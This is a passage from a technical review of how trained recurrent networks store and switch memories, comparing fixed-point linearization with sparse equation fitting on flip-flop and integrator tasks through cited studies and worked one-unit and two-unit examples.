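A flip-flop network has to hold its bits while the input is zero and change the right one when a pulse arrives. Nobody disputes that stable fixed points explain how the network holds its bits. Sussillo and Barak attribute the changes to saddles between the memories. Others argue that a list of fixed points leaves out the border between the basins of attraction, or the effect of the pulse on the dynamics. None of the studies below fits a sparse equation to a trained flip-flop network, so the only direct comparison of the two methods in this section is a worked example with one unit.

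### Memories and saddles in the three-bit network

Sussillo and Barak trained their 1,000-unit network with FORCE learning, which here adjusts only the output weights. The outputs feed back into the network, so changing those weights also changes the recurrent dynamics. With the input at zero, they found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction each, and the other two have four unstable directions each.

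If the eight memories are the corners of a cube, changing one bit means moving along an edge. As before, a saddle with one unstable direction sends states to one of two memories. The cube has only 12 edges, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. Trajectories leaving the two points with four unstable directions seemed to connect three memories, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

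One test of whether the network uses its saddles was to raise the amplitude of the pulse that switches the memory from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the amplitude rose, the state came closer to a saddle, until the pulse was large enough to move it to the new memory. This is good evidence that the saddle sets the threshold for that switch, but weaker evidence about how a full-strength pulse works. A pulse that barely fails or barely succeeds leaves the state near the border between two basins, and the state then follows the border towards the saddle. That would happen whatever route the state takes after a full-strength pulse.

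The list of 26 fixed points is also incomplete. In a plane, attractors plus repellers minus saddles must equal 1. More generally, in a bounded network of any size with no neutral fixed points, the points with an even number of unstable directions must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The list has 10 even points and 16 odd ones, so the search missed at least seven even ones.

Three independent bits would have 27 fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, 6 with two, and 1 point with three. The six saddles with two unstable directions lie at the centres of the cube's faces, each surrounded by four attractors. Sussillo and Barak started their search from states on one-bit transitions, so they could easily have missed these saddles, which would matter mainly when two pulses arrive together.

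The natural sparse model of three bits is $\dot x_i = x_i - x_i^3$ for $i = 1, 2, 3$, which has six terms. A system of three cubic equations in three latent variables has at most 27 isolated fixed points, each with at most three unstable directions. The network has at least 33 fixed points, two of them with four unstable directions, so no such system can reproduce them all, though the missing ones may play no part in the task.

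The same memory states appear in different networks. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) also finds eight fixed points arranged in a cube, in a 64-unit tanh network trained by ordinary gradient descent. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) concludes that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions. That conclusion is too strong for the flip-flop, because co-training with a Jacobian switching model changed the stability of the fixed points.

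*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) gives more evidence that saddles vary. It studies almost-linear RNNs on the two-bit and three-bit tasks. Each linear region can contain at most one isolated fixed point, so $Q$ fixed points need at least $Q$ regions. Because small networks are hard to train directly, Tamura and Tanaka trained networks with ten ReLU units, made some units linear without merging any two regions that contained fixed points, and retrained the networks. This raised the rate of reaching a minimal network from about 48% to 92% for two bits and from 29% to 78% for three.

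In the retrained networks, pulses moved the state between memories through regions that contain saddles, as Sussillo and Barak's account predicts. Every successful network had its memories in the expected places. But only 55% of the expected saddles were present in two-bit networks and 41% in three-bit networks, counting a saddle as present if it was within 0.3 of the position that independent bits would give. The larger parent networks had even fewer, 37% and 28%, yet they generally made fewer errors on the task. A network can therefore switch well without all the expected saddles. It may still have saddles elsewhere, since the count excludes any that are farther than 0.3 from an expected position.

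### One bit, worked both ways

Take the single self-exciting unit used earlier and add an input $I$:

$$\dot x = -x + 2\tanh x + I .$$

As before, the attractors without input are at ±1.92, each with a rate of −0.83. The unstable point at 0, with a rate of +1, separates their basins.

For the sparse fit, spread the samples evenly over the interval from −2.5 to 2.5, instead of using ten states as before, and let the library contain $x$ and $x^3$. Least squares chooses the coefficients $a$ and $b$ that solve

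$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.208 & 19.531 \\ 19.531 & 87.193 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.260 \\ -1.024 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix holds the integrals of $x^2$, $x^4$ and $x^6$ from 0 to 2.5, and the right-hand side holds the integrals of the true velocity times $x$ and times $x^3$. The solution is

$$\dot x \approx 0.587\,x - 0.143\,x^3 + I,$$

with attractors at ±2.02.

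Now suppose the unit stores +1 and a constant input $I = -A$ pushes it towards the other memory. As $A$ grows, the attractor and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet where the slope of the velocity is zero, which requires $\tanh^2 x = \tfrac12$, or $x = 0.881$. The input needed to get there is

$$A = \sqrt2 - 0.881 = 0.533 .$$

With any stronger input, the unit has no resting state on the positive side and must flip. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, derive the general threshold for a discrete-time unit that excites itself with weight $m$,

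$$w = m\sqrt{\tfrac{m-1}{m}} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{\tfrac{m-1}{m}},$$

which gives the same 0.533 for $m = 2$.

The threshold in the cubic is 0.457. In the linear system at the attractor, an input of strength $A$ shifts the resting point by $A/0.83$, so the resting point reaches 0 only at $A = 1.60$. Comparing the cubic with this system alone is unfair to fixed-point linearization, because the list also includes the linear system at 0. Under the nearest-point rule, the unit switches to that system at $x = 0.96$, where the velocity is $0.96 - A$, so the state turns back unless $A$ exceeds 0.96.

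Flip-flop pulses are brief, so their length matters too. To flip the bit, a pulse has to bring the state to 0 before it ends, which takes a time of

$$T = \int_0^{1.92} \frac{dx}{A + x - 2\tanh x}.$$

The table compares the true unit with the three approximations. Each starts from its own attractor.

| | True unit | Cubic fit | Nearest of three linear systems | Linear system at the attractor alone |
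|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractors | ±1.92 | ±2.02 | ±1.92 | 1.92 |
| Rate at the attractors | −0.83 | −1.17 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Rate at 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | none |
| Sustained input that flips the bit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| Shortest pulse that flips it, strength 1 | 3.08 | 2.99 | 5.08 | never flips |
| Shortest pulse that flips it, strength 2 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.92 |

Linearization describes storage correctly, and the cubic describes the switch better. For a pulse of strength 1, the cubic's switching time is only 3% too short, while the nearest-point rule's is 65% too long. The cubic's time is accurate even though both of its rates are off by about 41%, because the time depends on the velocity along the whole path. But an input of 0.5, held long enough, would flip the cubic and not the true unit.

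The ranking reverses for very short, strong pulses. As the pulse shortens, the strength times length needed to flip the memory approaches the distance from the attractor to the unstable point. The list of fixed points gives this distance exactly (1.92), while the cubic gives 2.02.

With $\tanh x$ in the library, the fit is again exact. The coefficients are −1 for $x$, 0 for $x^3$ and 2 for $\tanh x$, so every entry in the table then matches the true unit.

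An analyst can also find the sustained threshold of 0.533 exactly by repeating the fixed-point search at increasing constant inputs until the attractor disappears. The errors of 0.96 and 1.60 come from extrapolating linear systems computed at zero input. But repeating the search still doesn't show how long a pulse must last, which depends on how fast the network's state moves between fixed points.

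### Where the basins meet

With one variable, the border between two basins is a single fixed point, but with 100 variables it is a 99-dimensional surface, and finding the fixed points locates only some of the points on it. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) object that an analyst therefore can't tell from the fixed points alone whether a given push will move the network's state across the border. The objection carries some weight because Barak also co-authored the original flip-flop analysis.

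Their alternative is to learn a function $\psi$ of the hidden state that grows exponentially along trajectories:

$$\nabla\psi(h)\cdot v(h) = \lambda\,\psi(h), \qquad \lambda > 0 .$$

A state on the border between two basins stays on it and typically approaches a saddle. There $\psi$ cannot keep growing, so it has to be zero along the whole border. Off the border, it grows without limit as the state approaches an attractor. For $\dot x = x - x^3$ and $\lambda = 1$, a solution is

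$$\psi(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{|1-x^2|}} .$$

Between the attractors, this coordinate is the $q$ from an earlier example. Although $q$ failed as a model of memory, it can be used to find the border because it is zero exactly at the unstable point.

Dabholkar and Barak represent $\psi$ with a neural network and train it to satisfy the equation. The equation also has useless solutions, such as a function that is zero throughout one basin. With two bits, a solution can mark the border for one bit but not the other. They therefore train several functions and penalize any whose average is far from zero. They also sample states around known points on the border, which they locate by simulating the recurrent network from points on a line between two attractors.

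They tested the method on a 64-unit network trained on the one-bit task. They drew curved paths between the two memories through all 64 dimensions, ran the network from 100 points on each path, and noted where the final memory changed. The zeros of the learned function closely matched these border points. Using the function, they also found a shorter push across the border than the one along the straight line to the other memory. In a three-unit network with two bits, a push whose direction was chosen using the border flipped the memory, but a push of the same size towards the desired attractor did not.

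This is strong evidence that the direction of a push matters and that the positions of the memories are a poor guide to it. However, a small training error does not guarantee a small error in the border. Since $\psi$ is itself a neural network, it also predicts the result of a push without a readable explanation.

The saddles do contain some of this information. At a saddle with one unstable direction, the left eigenvector $l$ of that direction is perpendicular to the border. The condition

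$$l\cdot(h - h^*) = 0$$

therefore gives a flat approximation to the border near the saddle $h^*$. In the two-variable system from the start of the report, $l$ is proportional to $(0.79, 0.58)$. Starting from the attractor at $(1, \tfrac12)$, a push along the first axis alone has to be 1.37 long to cross the flat border and 1.35 to cross the true one. The approximation is good even though the state crosses about 0.6 away from the saddle, but it could be much worse where the border bends more.

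It is also unavailable when the border contains no fixed points. Dabholkar and Barak construct a system that circles at constant speed while its radius obeys $\dot r = (r-2) - (r-2)^3$. The border is the unstable circle at $r = 2$, where the motion never stops. The flip-flop networks discussed here do have saddles, but networks trained on other tasks may not.

Ceni and colleagues measure how far each memory is from the border. Their excitability threshold is the shortest distance from one attractor to the basin of another. They call the resulting graph, with attractors as nodes and possible switches as edges, an excitable network attractor.

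The first network, built by hand, has two units and four attractors near the corners of a square. Two of the memories have a threshold of 0.49 for changing one bit, and the other two have a threshold of 1.39. The attractors are placed almost symmetrically, so their positions alone don't show that two memories are nearly three times as hard to leave. The distances to the nearest saddles agree with the thresholds, so the attractors are enough to explain this network only when combined with the saddles.

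In a large network, the shortest way out of a basin may lie along a direction in which no input can push the state. Ceni and colleagues therefore record how pulses displace the state near each attractor, lay a grid of points over the subspace of those displacements, and run the network from every point without further input. These runs give the distance to each neighbouring basin and that basin's share of the grid points that leave the original memory. Dividing the share by the distance gives the "effective excitability" of a switch.

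They applied the method to 500-unit networks on the two-bit task. One network had a low overall error but made a visible mistake, and its graph had six attractors instead of four. One of the two extra attractors produced an output of (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the correct (−1, −1). The edge leading to it from the correct memory had a relatively high effective excitability, which explains why the state went there. A standard search would also have found the extra attractor, but would not have shown how easily the network enters it.

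Ceni and colleagues also compared two networks that had learned the task equally well. One broke down at a noise level of 0.08 and the other at 0.14. The graph of the first had two switches that the task does not require. Two networks are too few to establish that such switches cause the weakness. The grid was also coarse. Twelve points across 18 units leave gaps of about 1.6, so a small basin could fit between them.

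### What a pulse does to the dynamics

The border and the thresholds belong to the network at zero input, and they treat a pulse as a displacement. But an input also changes the vector field for as long as it lasts. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, show this in a rank-two network trained on the two-bit task. Each unit $j$ applies tanh to its total input, including a constant $b_j$. If $r$ holds the unit activities, the latent variables are $\kappa_p = \frac1N\sum_j n_j^{(p)} r_j$ and obey

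$$\tau\dot\kappa_p = -\kappa_p + \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N n_j^{(p)}\tanh\Bigl(\sum_{q=1}^2 m_j^{(q)}\kappa_q + (Bu)_j + b_j\Bigr), \qquad p = 1, 2 .$$

Unlike the earlier low-rank derivation, this version needs no extra variables for smoothed inputs, so the whole switch can be drawn in a plane.

With no input, the plane contains four attractors. When Dinc and colleagues turned on the first input, two of them disappeared. Such a qualitative change in the dynamics is called a bifurcation, and the single unit also undergoes one at an input of 0.533. Bifurcations offer a different explanation of switching, in which the pulse removes the attractor that held the old memory and the state moves towards one that remains. When the pulse ends, all four attractors return and the state settles into the one whose basin it has reached.

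The bifurcation alone does not guarantee a switch. A pulse of strength 1 removes the single unit's old memory at once, but the bit flips only if the pulse lasts 3.08 time units. If it ends sooner, the state is still in the old basin and returns to the old memory. The basin boundary at zero input therefore matters even in this account. Sussillo and Barak could not have seen such a bifurcation, because they searched with the input off. A second search with each input held on would connect the two accounts with little extra computation.

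Among these studies, the result from Dinc and colleagues is the best support for a global equation of a trained flip-flop network, because the equation covers both storage and switching. However, the result comes from one representative network with restricted rank, and the equation isn't sparse, since its sum has one tanh term for every unit.

A sparse fit would also need the right latent variables, and the input pulses make them hard to choose. In a 500-unit network that performed the task well, Ceni and colleagues found that all the fixed points lay in one plane and that the state spent most of its time close to it. But the pulses drove the state out of the plane, and the switches took place in a three-dimensional subspace. Sussillo and Barak also found that their pulses acted outside the first three principal components. An equation fitted in the leading components would therefore mostly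 describe storage. The rank-two network avoids this problem because its latent variables come from the weights, not from the variance of the activity.

Linear systems can also describe the switch itself, before the state comes near a fixed point. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* linearizes the network at successive moments and intervenes on its units during limited time windows. Away from fixed points, the constant term of the expansion is large, but the Jacobian still determines how a small disturbance grows or shrinks relative to the moving state.

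In the one-unit example, interventions of the same size can have different effects at different moments of the switch. Under a constant pulse, a small disturbance changes in proportion to the speed of the state. With a pulse of strength 1, the speed is 1 at the start, falls to 0.47 at $x = 0.88$, and returns to 1 at $x = 0$. By the time the state reaches 0, a disturbance at the slowest point has grown 2.1-fold, while one at the start has only regained its original size.

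The study applied its method to a flip-flop task with a context cue. Its networks followed Dale's law, so each unit either excited or inhibited all its targets. The study found separate circuits for keeping a memory, switching it and responding to the context. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuit, while inhibitory units took part during switching. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same and the gating circuit reorganized.

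This supports the view that storage and switching need separate explanations, and the interventions make it stronger evidence than a correlation. The method was checked against known answers on two other tasks, a ring attractor and inference in a hidden Markov model, but the flip-flop has no known circuit to compare with. The results identify which units matter and when, although they don't provide a threshold like 0.533.

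### A flip-flop as logic

Engineers describe a flip-flop with a truth table, so a differential equation may be the wrong way to explain one. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) presents MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that turns a trained RNN into a short Python program. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. The hidden states often form tight clusters, and MIPS treats each cluster as one state of a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. In one example, about 10,000 hidden states form four clusters, which represent two bits.

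MIPS then writes the machine's transitions as a lookup table and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table. When the values are bits, it can always write a Boolean formula. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

As a worked example, apply this idea to the flip-flop. Let $b$ be the stored bit, $S$ a pulse of +1 and $R$ a pulse of −1, each either true or false. The next value of the bit is

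$$b' = S \lor (b \land \lnot R).$$

The bit is on if a positive pulse has just arrived, or if it was already on and no negative pulse arrived. The two-bit task of Ceni and colleagues has four memories and five possible inputs, so its table has 20 entries. Two copies of this formula, one for each bit, reproduce all 20. Together they are shorter than any differential equation here, and they are exact as long as the pulses have full strength and the network makes no mistakes.

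But the formula would be the same for every network that performs the task perfectly. The 1,000-unit and 64-unit networks each have eight memories, which give the same three copies of the formula whatever saddles lie between them. The formula also doesn't cover a pulse of strength 0.5 or one that ends too soon. Extracting a state machine from an imperfect network could be more informative, because a spurious attractor like the one Ceni and colleagues found would appear as an extra state. MIPS would normally exclude such a network, because it looks for perfect test accuracy before starting the extraction.

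The search also takes much more computation as the number of bits grows. MIPS tries all $(2^b)!$ ways of assigning the $2^b$ clusters to strings of $b$ bits, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four.

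## Integration: whether the line of slow points is an attractor

The usual explanation of a trained integrator is a line attractor. In a strict line attractor, every state on the line is a fixed point, so the network holds a stored total indefinitely. But a trained network may have a line along which the state drifts slowly towards one or a few fixed points, so the total gradually fades or shifts. The two kinds of network can behave almost identically over a trial.

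None of the studies below applies both linearization and sparse regression to the same trained integrator, so the direct comparisons in this section are worked examples.

### Networks that count words

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and their co-authors found a line attractor in networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained plain RNNs, UGRNNs, GRUs and LSTMs on three data sets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then analysed the best network for each of the twelve combinations of architecture and data set.

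Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. With the input at zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curve whose main direction matches the readout weights. They then linearized the network at each point. In discrete time, a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has the time constant

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|,$$

measured here in words. The slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average Yelp review has about 175. After 175 more words, the slowest mode therefore keeps 84% of a word's effect, and the next two keep 17%.

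The linear account also predicts what each word does. If $J_{\rm in}$ is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, a word $w$ changes the state $k$ words later by about

$$\lambda_1^k\, r_1\,(l_1\cdot J_{\rm in}w).$$

For a line attractor, $r_1$ should point along the curve, and the number in brackets should have opposite signs for positive and negative words. Both predictions held, and the number was close to zero for neutral words. The network therefore mostly adds up positive and negative words, regardless of their order.

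Classification accuracy is largely consistent with this. A classifier that ignores word order got 93.4% of Yelp reviews right, while the gated networks got between 95.1% and 95.8%. On IMDB, the order-blind classifier got 88.5%, better than all four recurrent networks. Counting words is therefore nearly enough, although the gated networks must do something more on Yelp. The team suggests that they may detect phrases such as "not bad".

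The linear account works less well as a simulation. Linearizing around the nearest fixed point gave an error of about 10% for a single step. These errors built up over whole reviews, and accuracy fell far below the LSTM's. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task does not need the nonlinearity that the approximation misses. The plain RNN trained on Yelp was an exception to the finding because it had an unstable oscillation.

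None of this establishes a continuum of fixed points. The team accepted a state as a fixed point if $q$, here the mean squared change per unit in one step, was below $10^{-8}$. Suppose the network had only one true fixed point, and the state returned to it with a time constant of 1,000 words. If the units typically differed by $d$ from their values at that point, they would move by about $d/1000$ per word, and the state would pass the cutoff whenever $d$ was below 0.1. The test would then accept a whole stretch of the curve as fixed points.

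The team also ran the network without input and found that the state nearly stopped within a few steps. This shows that the state quickly reaches the curve, but it would take a run of several thousand steps to see whether states at different positions on the curve eventually converge.

### A leak that either threshold can hide

Take an integrator with a small leak, and measure time in units of a single neuron's time constant:

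$$\dot x = -0.02\,x + u(t).$$

Without input, the stored total decays by 18% over ten time constants ($e^{-0.2} = 0.82$). The sentiment network's slowest mode decays by about the same percentage over an average review.

With exact velocities, SINDy's first fit gives the correct coefficients, −0.02 for $x$ and 1 for $u$. A threshold of 0.05 then deletes the leak term, $-0.02x$, and leaves $\dot x = u$, a perfect integrator. Measuring $x$ in different units helped with the cubic term in an earlier example, but it does not help here because the coefficient of $x$ is an eigenvalue, which only a different unit of time would change.

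The fixed-point search has the same difficulty with its speed function, $q = \tfrac12(0.02x)^2$, which is 0.0002 at $x = 1$. The table shows what an analyst would report if the totals lie between −1 and 1 and the search keeps every state where $q$ is below the cutoff.

| Cutoff for $q$ | States that pass | Likely report |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | −7.1 to 7.1 | a line covering the whole range |
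| $10^{-4}$ | −0.71 to 0.71 | a line covering most of the range |
| $10^{-8}$ | −0.007 to 0.007 | one fixed point |

All three rows describe the same system, and papers cited earlier use all three cutoffs. The Jacobian is −0.02 at every state, so an analyst who reads the eigenvalue will find the leak whatever the cutoff. The explanation omits the leak only if the analyst reports "a line attractor" without the time constant.

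After SINDy deletes the term, a test on new data may not reveal the mistake, because the term is at most 2% of the velocity while an input of size 1 is on. When the input is off, the term is the entire velocity, so the analyst should test the equation separately on states without input.

The leak can change a decision. Suppose one pulse adds 1 to the total and, ten time units later, a second pulse subtracts 0.9. The perfect integrator ends at +0.1 and the leaky one at −0.08, so they give opposite answers.

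Like the cutoff for $q$, SINDy's threshold should depend on the length of the trial. If a fractional loss of up to $\varepsilon$ over time $T$ is acceptable, SINDy can safely delete a leak smaller than about $\varepsilon/T$. For a loss of 5% over ten time units, that limit is 0.005, a tenth of the threshold used above.

### Why an exact line is fragile

A small change in the weights is enough to create such a leak. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

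$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + [1 - c\,x_2]_+, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + [1 - c\,x_1]_+ .$$

With $c = 1$, every state on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 0 along the line and −2 across it. The difference $s = x_1 - x_2$ is the stored value. As long as both brackets are positive, it obeys

$$\dot s = -(1-c)\,s .$$

A 2% change in the two weights alters what the network can store. With $c = 0.98$, the rate is −0.02, the leak from the previous example, and every state drifts to a single attractor at about $(0.505, 0.505)$. With $c = 1.02$, the rate is +0.02, the middle of the line becomes a saddle, and the state drifts to $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, so the integrator has become a flip-flop. After unlimited time, the original network still stores a continuous value, the one with $c = 0.98$ stores nothing, and the one with $c = 1.02$ stores one bit. After ten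 time units, a small stored value is unchanged in the original network, 18% too small with $c = 0.98$ and 22% too large with $c = 1.02$.

Ságodi and colleagues give a general reason for this similarity, using a theorem of Neil Fenichel. The theorem applies to a bounded continuous attractor in a sufficiently smooth system, provided the attraction towards it is strong everywhere. A small enough change to the vector field leaves an attracting curve or surface of the same shape, close to the original. States on it now move, at a speed proportional to the size of the change.

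They also prove a converse, that if the speed along such a slow surface never exceeds $\eta$, then changing the vector field by at most $\eta$ turns the surface into a true continuous attractor. The highest speed therefore measures how far a network is from a perfect memory. It also limits the error, since a stored value can move at most $\eta T$ in time $T$.

The same thing happens in models that store an angle on a ring of fixed points. In a six-unit model of how fruit flies keep track of their heading, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. Low-rank networks of finite size had either 4, 8 or 12 fixed points or a limit cycle. In every case an attracting ring remained. Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks on tasks that need a continuous memory, and report finding approximate attractors of this kind among the solutions.

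Small networks may not approximate a line attractor even this well. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019) describes two-unit GRUs trained to imitate simple target systems. When the target was a line attractor, the trained GRU had short stretches near its fixed points where the state moved slowly. A two-unit GRU failed to learn a ring attractor, although GRUs with more units did better. The paper also notes that a GRU's attractors lie between −1 and 1 in every unit, so no line attractor can be long enough for unlimited counting.

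### A ring made of two orbits

Marraffa and colleagues examined a ring attractor in the 256-unit network that Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained on many tasks. In their chosen task, the network receives an angle, holds it through a memory period, and outputs it when a "fixation" input turns off. Driscoll's group had found a circle of slow points and interpreted each position on it as one remembered angle.

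Marraffa and colleagues set the inputs to their values in the memory period, with the angle inputs off. They found a stable fixed point and an unstable one with two positive real eigenvalues. The trajectories leaving the unstable point form a two-dimensional surface, and the researchers used SSMLearn to fit a cubic model to it. The average distance between the trajectories and the surface was about 0.01, and the normalized error of the predicted trajectories was about 0.1.

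Setting the cubic model's velocity to zero gave one more unstable fixed point. Two orbits lead from it to the stable point, one in each direction around the circle, and together they form the ring. These orbits are called heteroclinic because they join two different fixed points. In this account, the network has no continuum of memories, and almost every remembered angle would eventually drift to the same value.

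The main argument for this account is structural stability. Small changes to a network destroy a continuum of fixed points, but a closed loop of heteroclinic orbits, which join fixed points, survives if the attraction towards the loop is stronger than the attraction along it. Marraffa and colleagues conclude that a ring that survives small changes must either be a limit cycle or consist of such orbits.

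The cubic fit is not the only reason to expect the second unstable point. If a closed curve of trajectories contains an attracting fixed point, it must contain at least one other fixed point, where the flow along the curve splits into two directions. But with a trajectory error of 0.1, the fit could misplace that point or miss further pairs of fixed points, so searching the full network around the ring would be a useful check.

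A worked example with the same arrangement of fixed points shows how the different methods would describe it. Let $r^2 = \eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2$ and

$$\dot\eta_1 = \eta_1(1-r^2) + 0.02\,\eta_2^2, \qquad \dot\eta_2 = \eta_2(1-r^2) - 0.02\,\eta_1\eta_2 .$$

The origin repels nearby states, and the circle $r = 1$ attracts them. On the circle, the angle obeys

$$\dot\theta = -0.02\sin\theta,$$

with a stable point at 0° and an unstable one at 180°. A stored angle of 90° becomes 79° after ten time units and 15° after a hundred.

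A cubic fit that keeps every term reproduces this drift. SINDy with a threshold of 0.05 deletes the two terms with coefficient 0.02 and produces a perfect ring of fixed points. Linearization can also mislead. At 90°, where the drift is fastest, the Jacobian's slower eigenvalue is −0.0004, which suggests a memory lasting 2,500 time units. But the drift comes from the constant term in the expansion, which analysts often drop. In the leaky integrator, the eigenvalue did reveal the problem, so an analyst should report both the eigenvalue and the remaining velocity at each slow point.

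The example also shows a limit of the argument from structural stability. Adding a constant rotation of 0.03 gives $\dot\theta = 0.03 - 0.02\sin\theta$, which is never zero, so both fixed points on the circle disappear and the ring becomes a limit cycle. The ring persists by Fenichel's theorem, but the fixed points on it survive only changes that are small compared with the drift. The slower the drift, the smaller the change needed to alter the number of fixed points, as in the low-rank networks that Ságodi and colleagues examined.

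The reply to the objection that continuous attractors are fragile applies here too. Behaviour that relies on working memory usually lasts at most a few tens of seconds, so if the drift takes a thousand seconds or longer, where it ends has no practical effect. Over a trial, the slow ring may be the right description, because it explains how the network can store any angle and how an input moves the stored value.

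The two descriptions predict different errors. On a ring with one stable point, remembered angles should shift towards that point from both sides, and the shift should grow with longer memory periods. In the worked example, the shift is largest for angles about a quarter-turn from the stable point. The heteroclinic orbits matter to the task if this pattern appears in the errors during a normal trial, but the ring is the more useful explanation if the pattern appears only after a delay many times longer.

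### Memories that are not at fixed points

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks of 1,000 units on a single memory task and found four mechanisms. Marraffa and colleagues therefore generalize too broadly when they suggest that their mechanism may be common to all RNNs trained on short-term memory.

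In each trial, the network receives two noisy signals, one after the other, each representing a handwritten 0 or 1. A delay follows each signal, and after the second delay the network must output the sum of the two digits. Ghazizadeh and Ching used a version of FORCE learning that corrects errors only during the delays and the response. To classify a network, they stopped trials at the end of a delay and ran the network without input for ten times the length of a trial.

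| Mechanism | Networks | What happens when the delay continues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | The state stays near the memory's own fixed point |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | The state leaves the memory and settles at a fixed point that all memories share |
| Limit cycle | 182 | The state joins a repeating cycle |
| Mixed | 105 | The outcome depends on the signal |

In an indirect network, the Jacobian at the shared fixed point has many eigenvalues close to zero. The memory moves along these slow directions during the delay, while a weighted sum of the firing rates stays nearly constant. The activity of individual units rises and falls, but the network can still read out the stored digit.

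Direct networks kept their memories even when the delay was five times as long as in training, but indirect networks gradually lost the correct answer once the delay exceeded about twice its training length.

Noise had the opposite effect. When Ghazizadeh and Ching added noise to the first signal, a modest amount made direct networks fail by pushing the state into the basin of a wrong memory. Indirect and limit-cycle networks withstood noise with more than ten times the variance of the signal, so an exact fixed point is not always the better memory.

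These results do not settle whether integrators have exact lines, since the networks stored one of two digits rather than a continuous value. Training also required the weighted sum to stay constant during the delay, and the indirect mechanism appeared only with the restricted error signal. The classification could also miss a slow leak. Ten trials last 350 time constants, which is long enough to expose a leak of 0.02, but a leak of 0.0005 would remove only 16% of the memory in that time, and the network could be misclassified as direct.

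Training conditions also determine what happens after the trial. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks to delay their responses. In smaller rank-two networks, whose flow they could draw in a plane, they found two solutions, one with a line or curve of slow points and one with a limit cycle. Both produce the same sequence of activity during the trial, but afterwards the network with slow points comes to rest, while the one with the limit cycle repeats the sequence.

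High learning rates and long delays favoured limit cycles. In one task with a 30-millisecond delay, adding a 30-millisecond period after the response changed the solution to a limit cycle. One network learned a line of slow points, then replaced it with a limit cycle as training continued. Kurtkaya and colleagues also analysed a one-variable model of the slow-point solution. The highest learning rate at which this model can learn falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay lowers the limit by a factor of 16 to 32.

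Because the error signal ends with the trial, the attractor that the network eventually reaches may reflect how it was trained more than what the task requires.

### SINDy on simulated decisions

Lenfesty, Bhattacharyya and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Uncovering dynamical equations of stochastic decision models using data-driven SINDy algorithm*, tested whether SINDy can recover the equation of an integrator from noisy activity. Their data came from four standard two-choice decision models with known equations. Because these models were not trained networks, the study tests the regression but not whether it can explain an RNN.

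The simplest is the drift-diffusion model, a perfect integrator of a constant signal $A$ and random noise:

$$dX = A\,dt + \sigma\,dW .$$

The decision ends when $X$ reaches 1 or −1. Lenfesty and colleagues varied $A$ from 0 to 0.04 and set $\sigma$ to 0.11. Even at the strongest signal, the typical random change in $X$ over one time step of 0.1 is nearly nine times the change due to the signal.

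Two other models have a pair of competing accumulators:

$$dy_1 = (-k y_1 - b y_2 + S_1)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_1, \qquad dy_2 = (-k y_2 - b y_1 + S_2)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_2 .$$

The difference $y_1 - y_2$ changes at the rate $b - k$, as in the two-unit network of Ságodi and colleagues. In the unstable version, $k = 3$ and $b = 4$, so the difference grows. In the balanced version, both are 10, so the difference is a perfect integrator. Both versions use a noise level of 0.11. The fourth model is bistable, with linear, cubic and fifth-order terms and a noise level of 0.01.

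They simulated 10,000 trials at each of 41 signal-to-noise ratios. They fitted SINDy to single trials, averaged the coefficients from those fits, and separately fitted it to all trials together (4,000 of them for the bistable model). The table gives the coefficients from the joint fit at the strongest signal.

| Model | True coefficients | Recovered coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion | signal 0.04 | 0.041 |
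| Unstable accumulators | decay −3, −3; inhibition −4, −4 | −2.89, −2.30; −3.79, −3.78 |
| Balanced accumulators | decay −10, −10; inhibition −10, −10 | −0.87, −0.87; −0.90, −0.92 |
| Bistable | linear term 0.05 | 0.13, with false second- and fourth-order terms |

The recovered cubic coefficient of the bistable model was 3.68. The paper gives the true value as 1 in the main text and −1 in the supplement, and the estimate is far from both.

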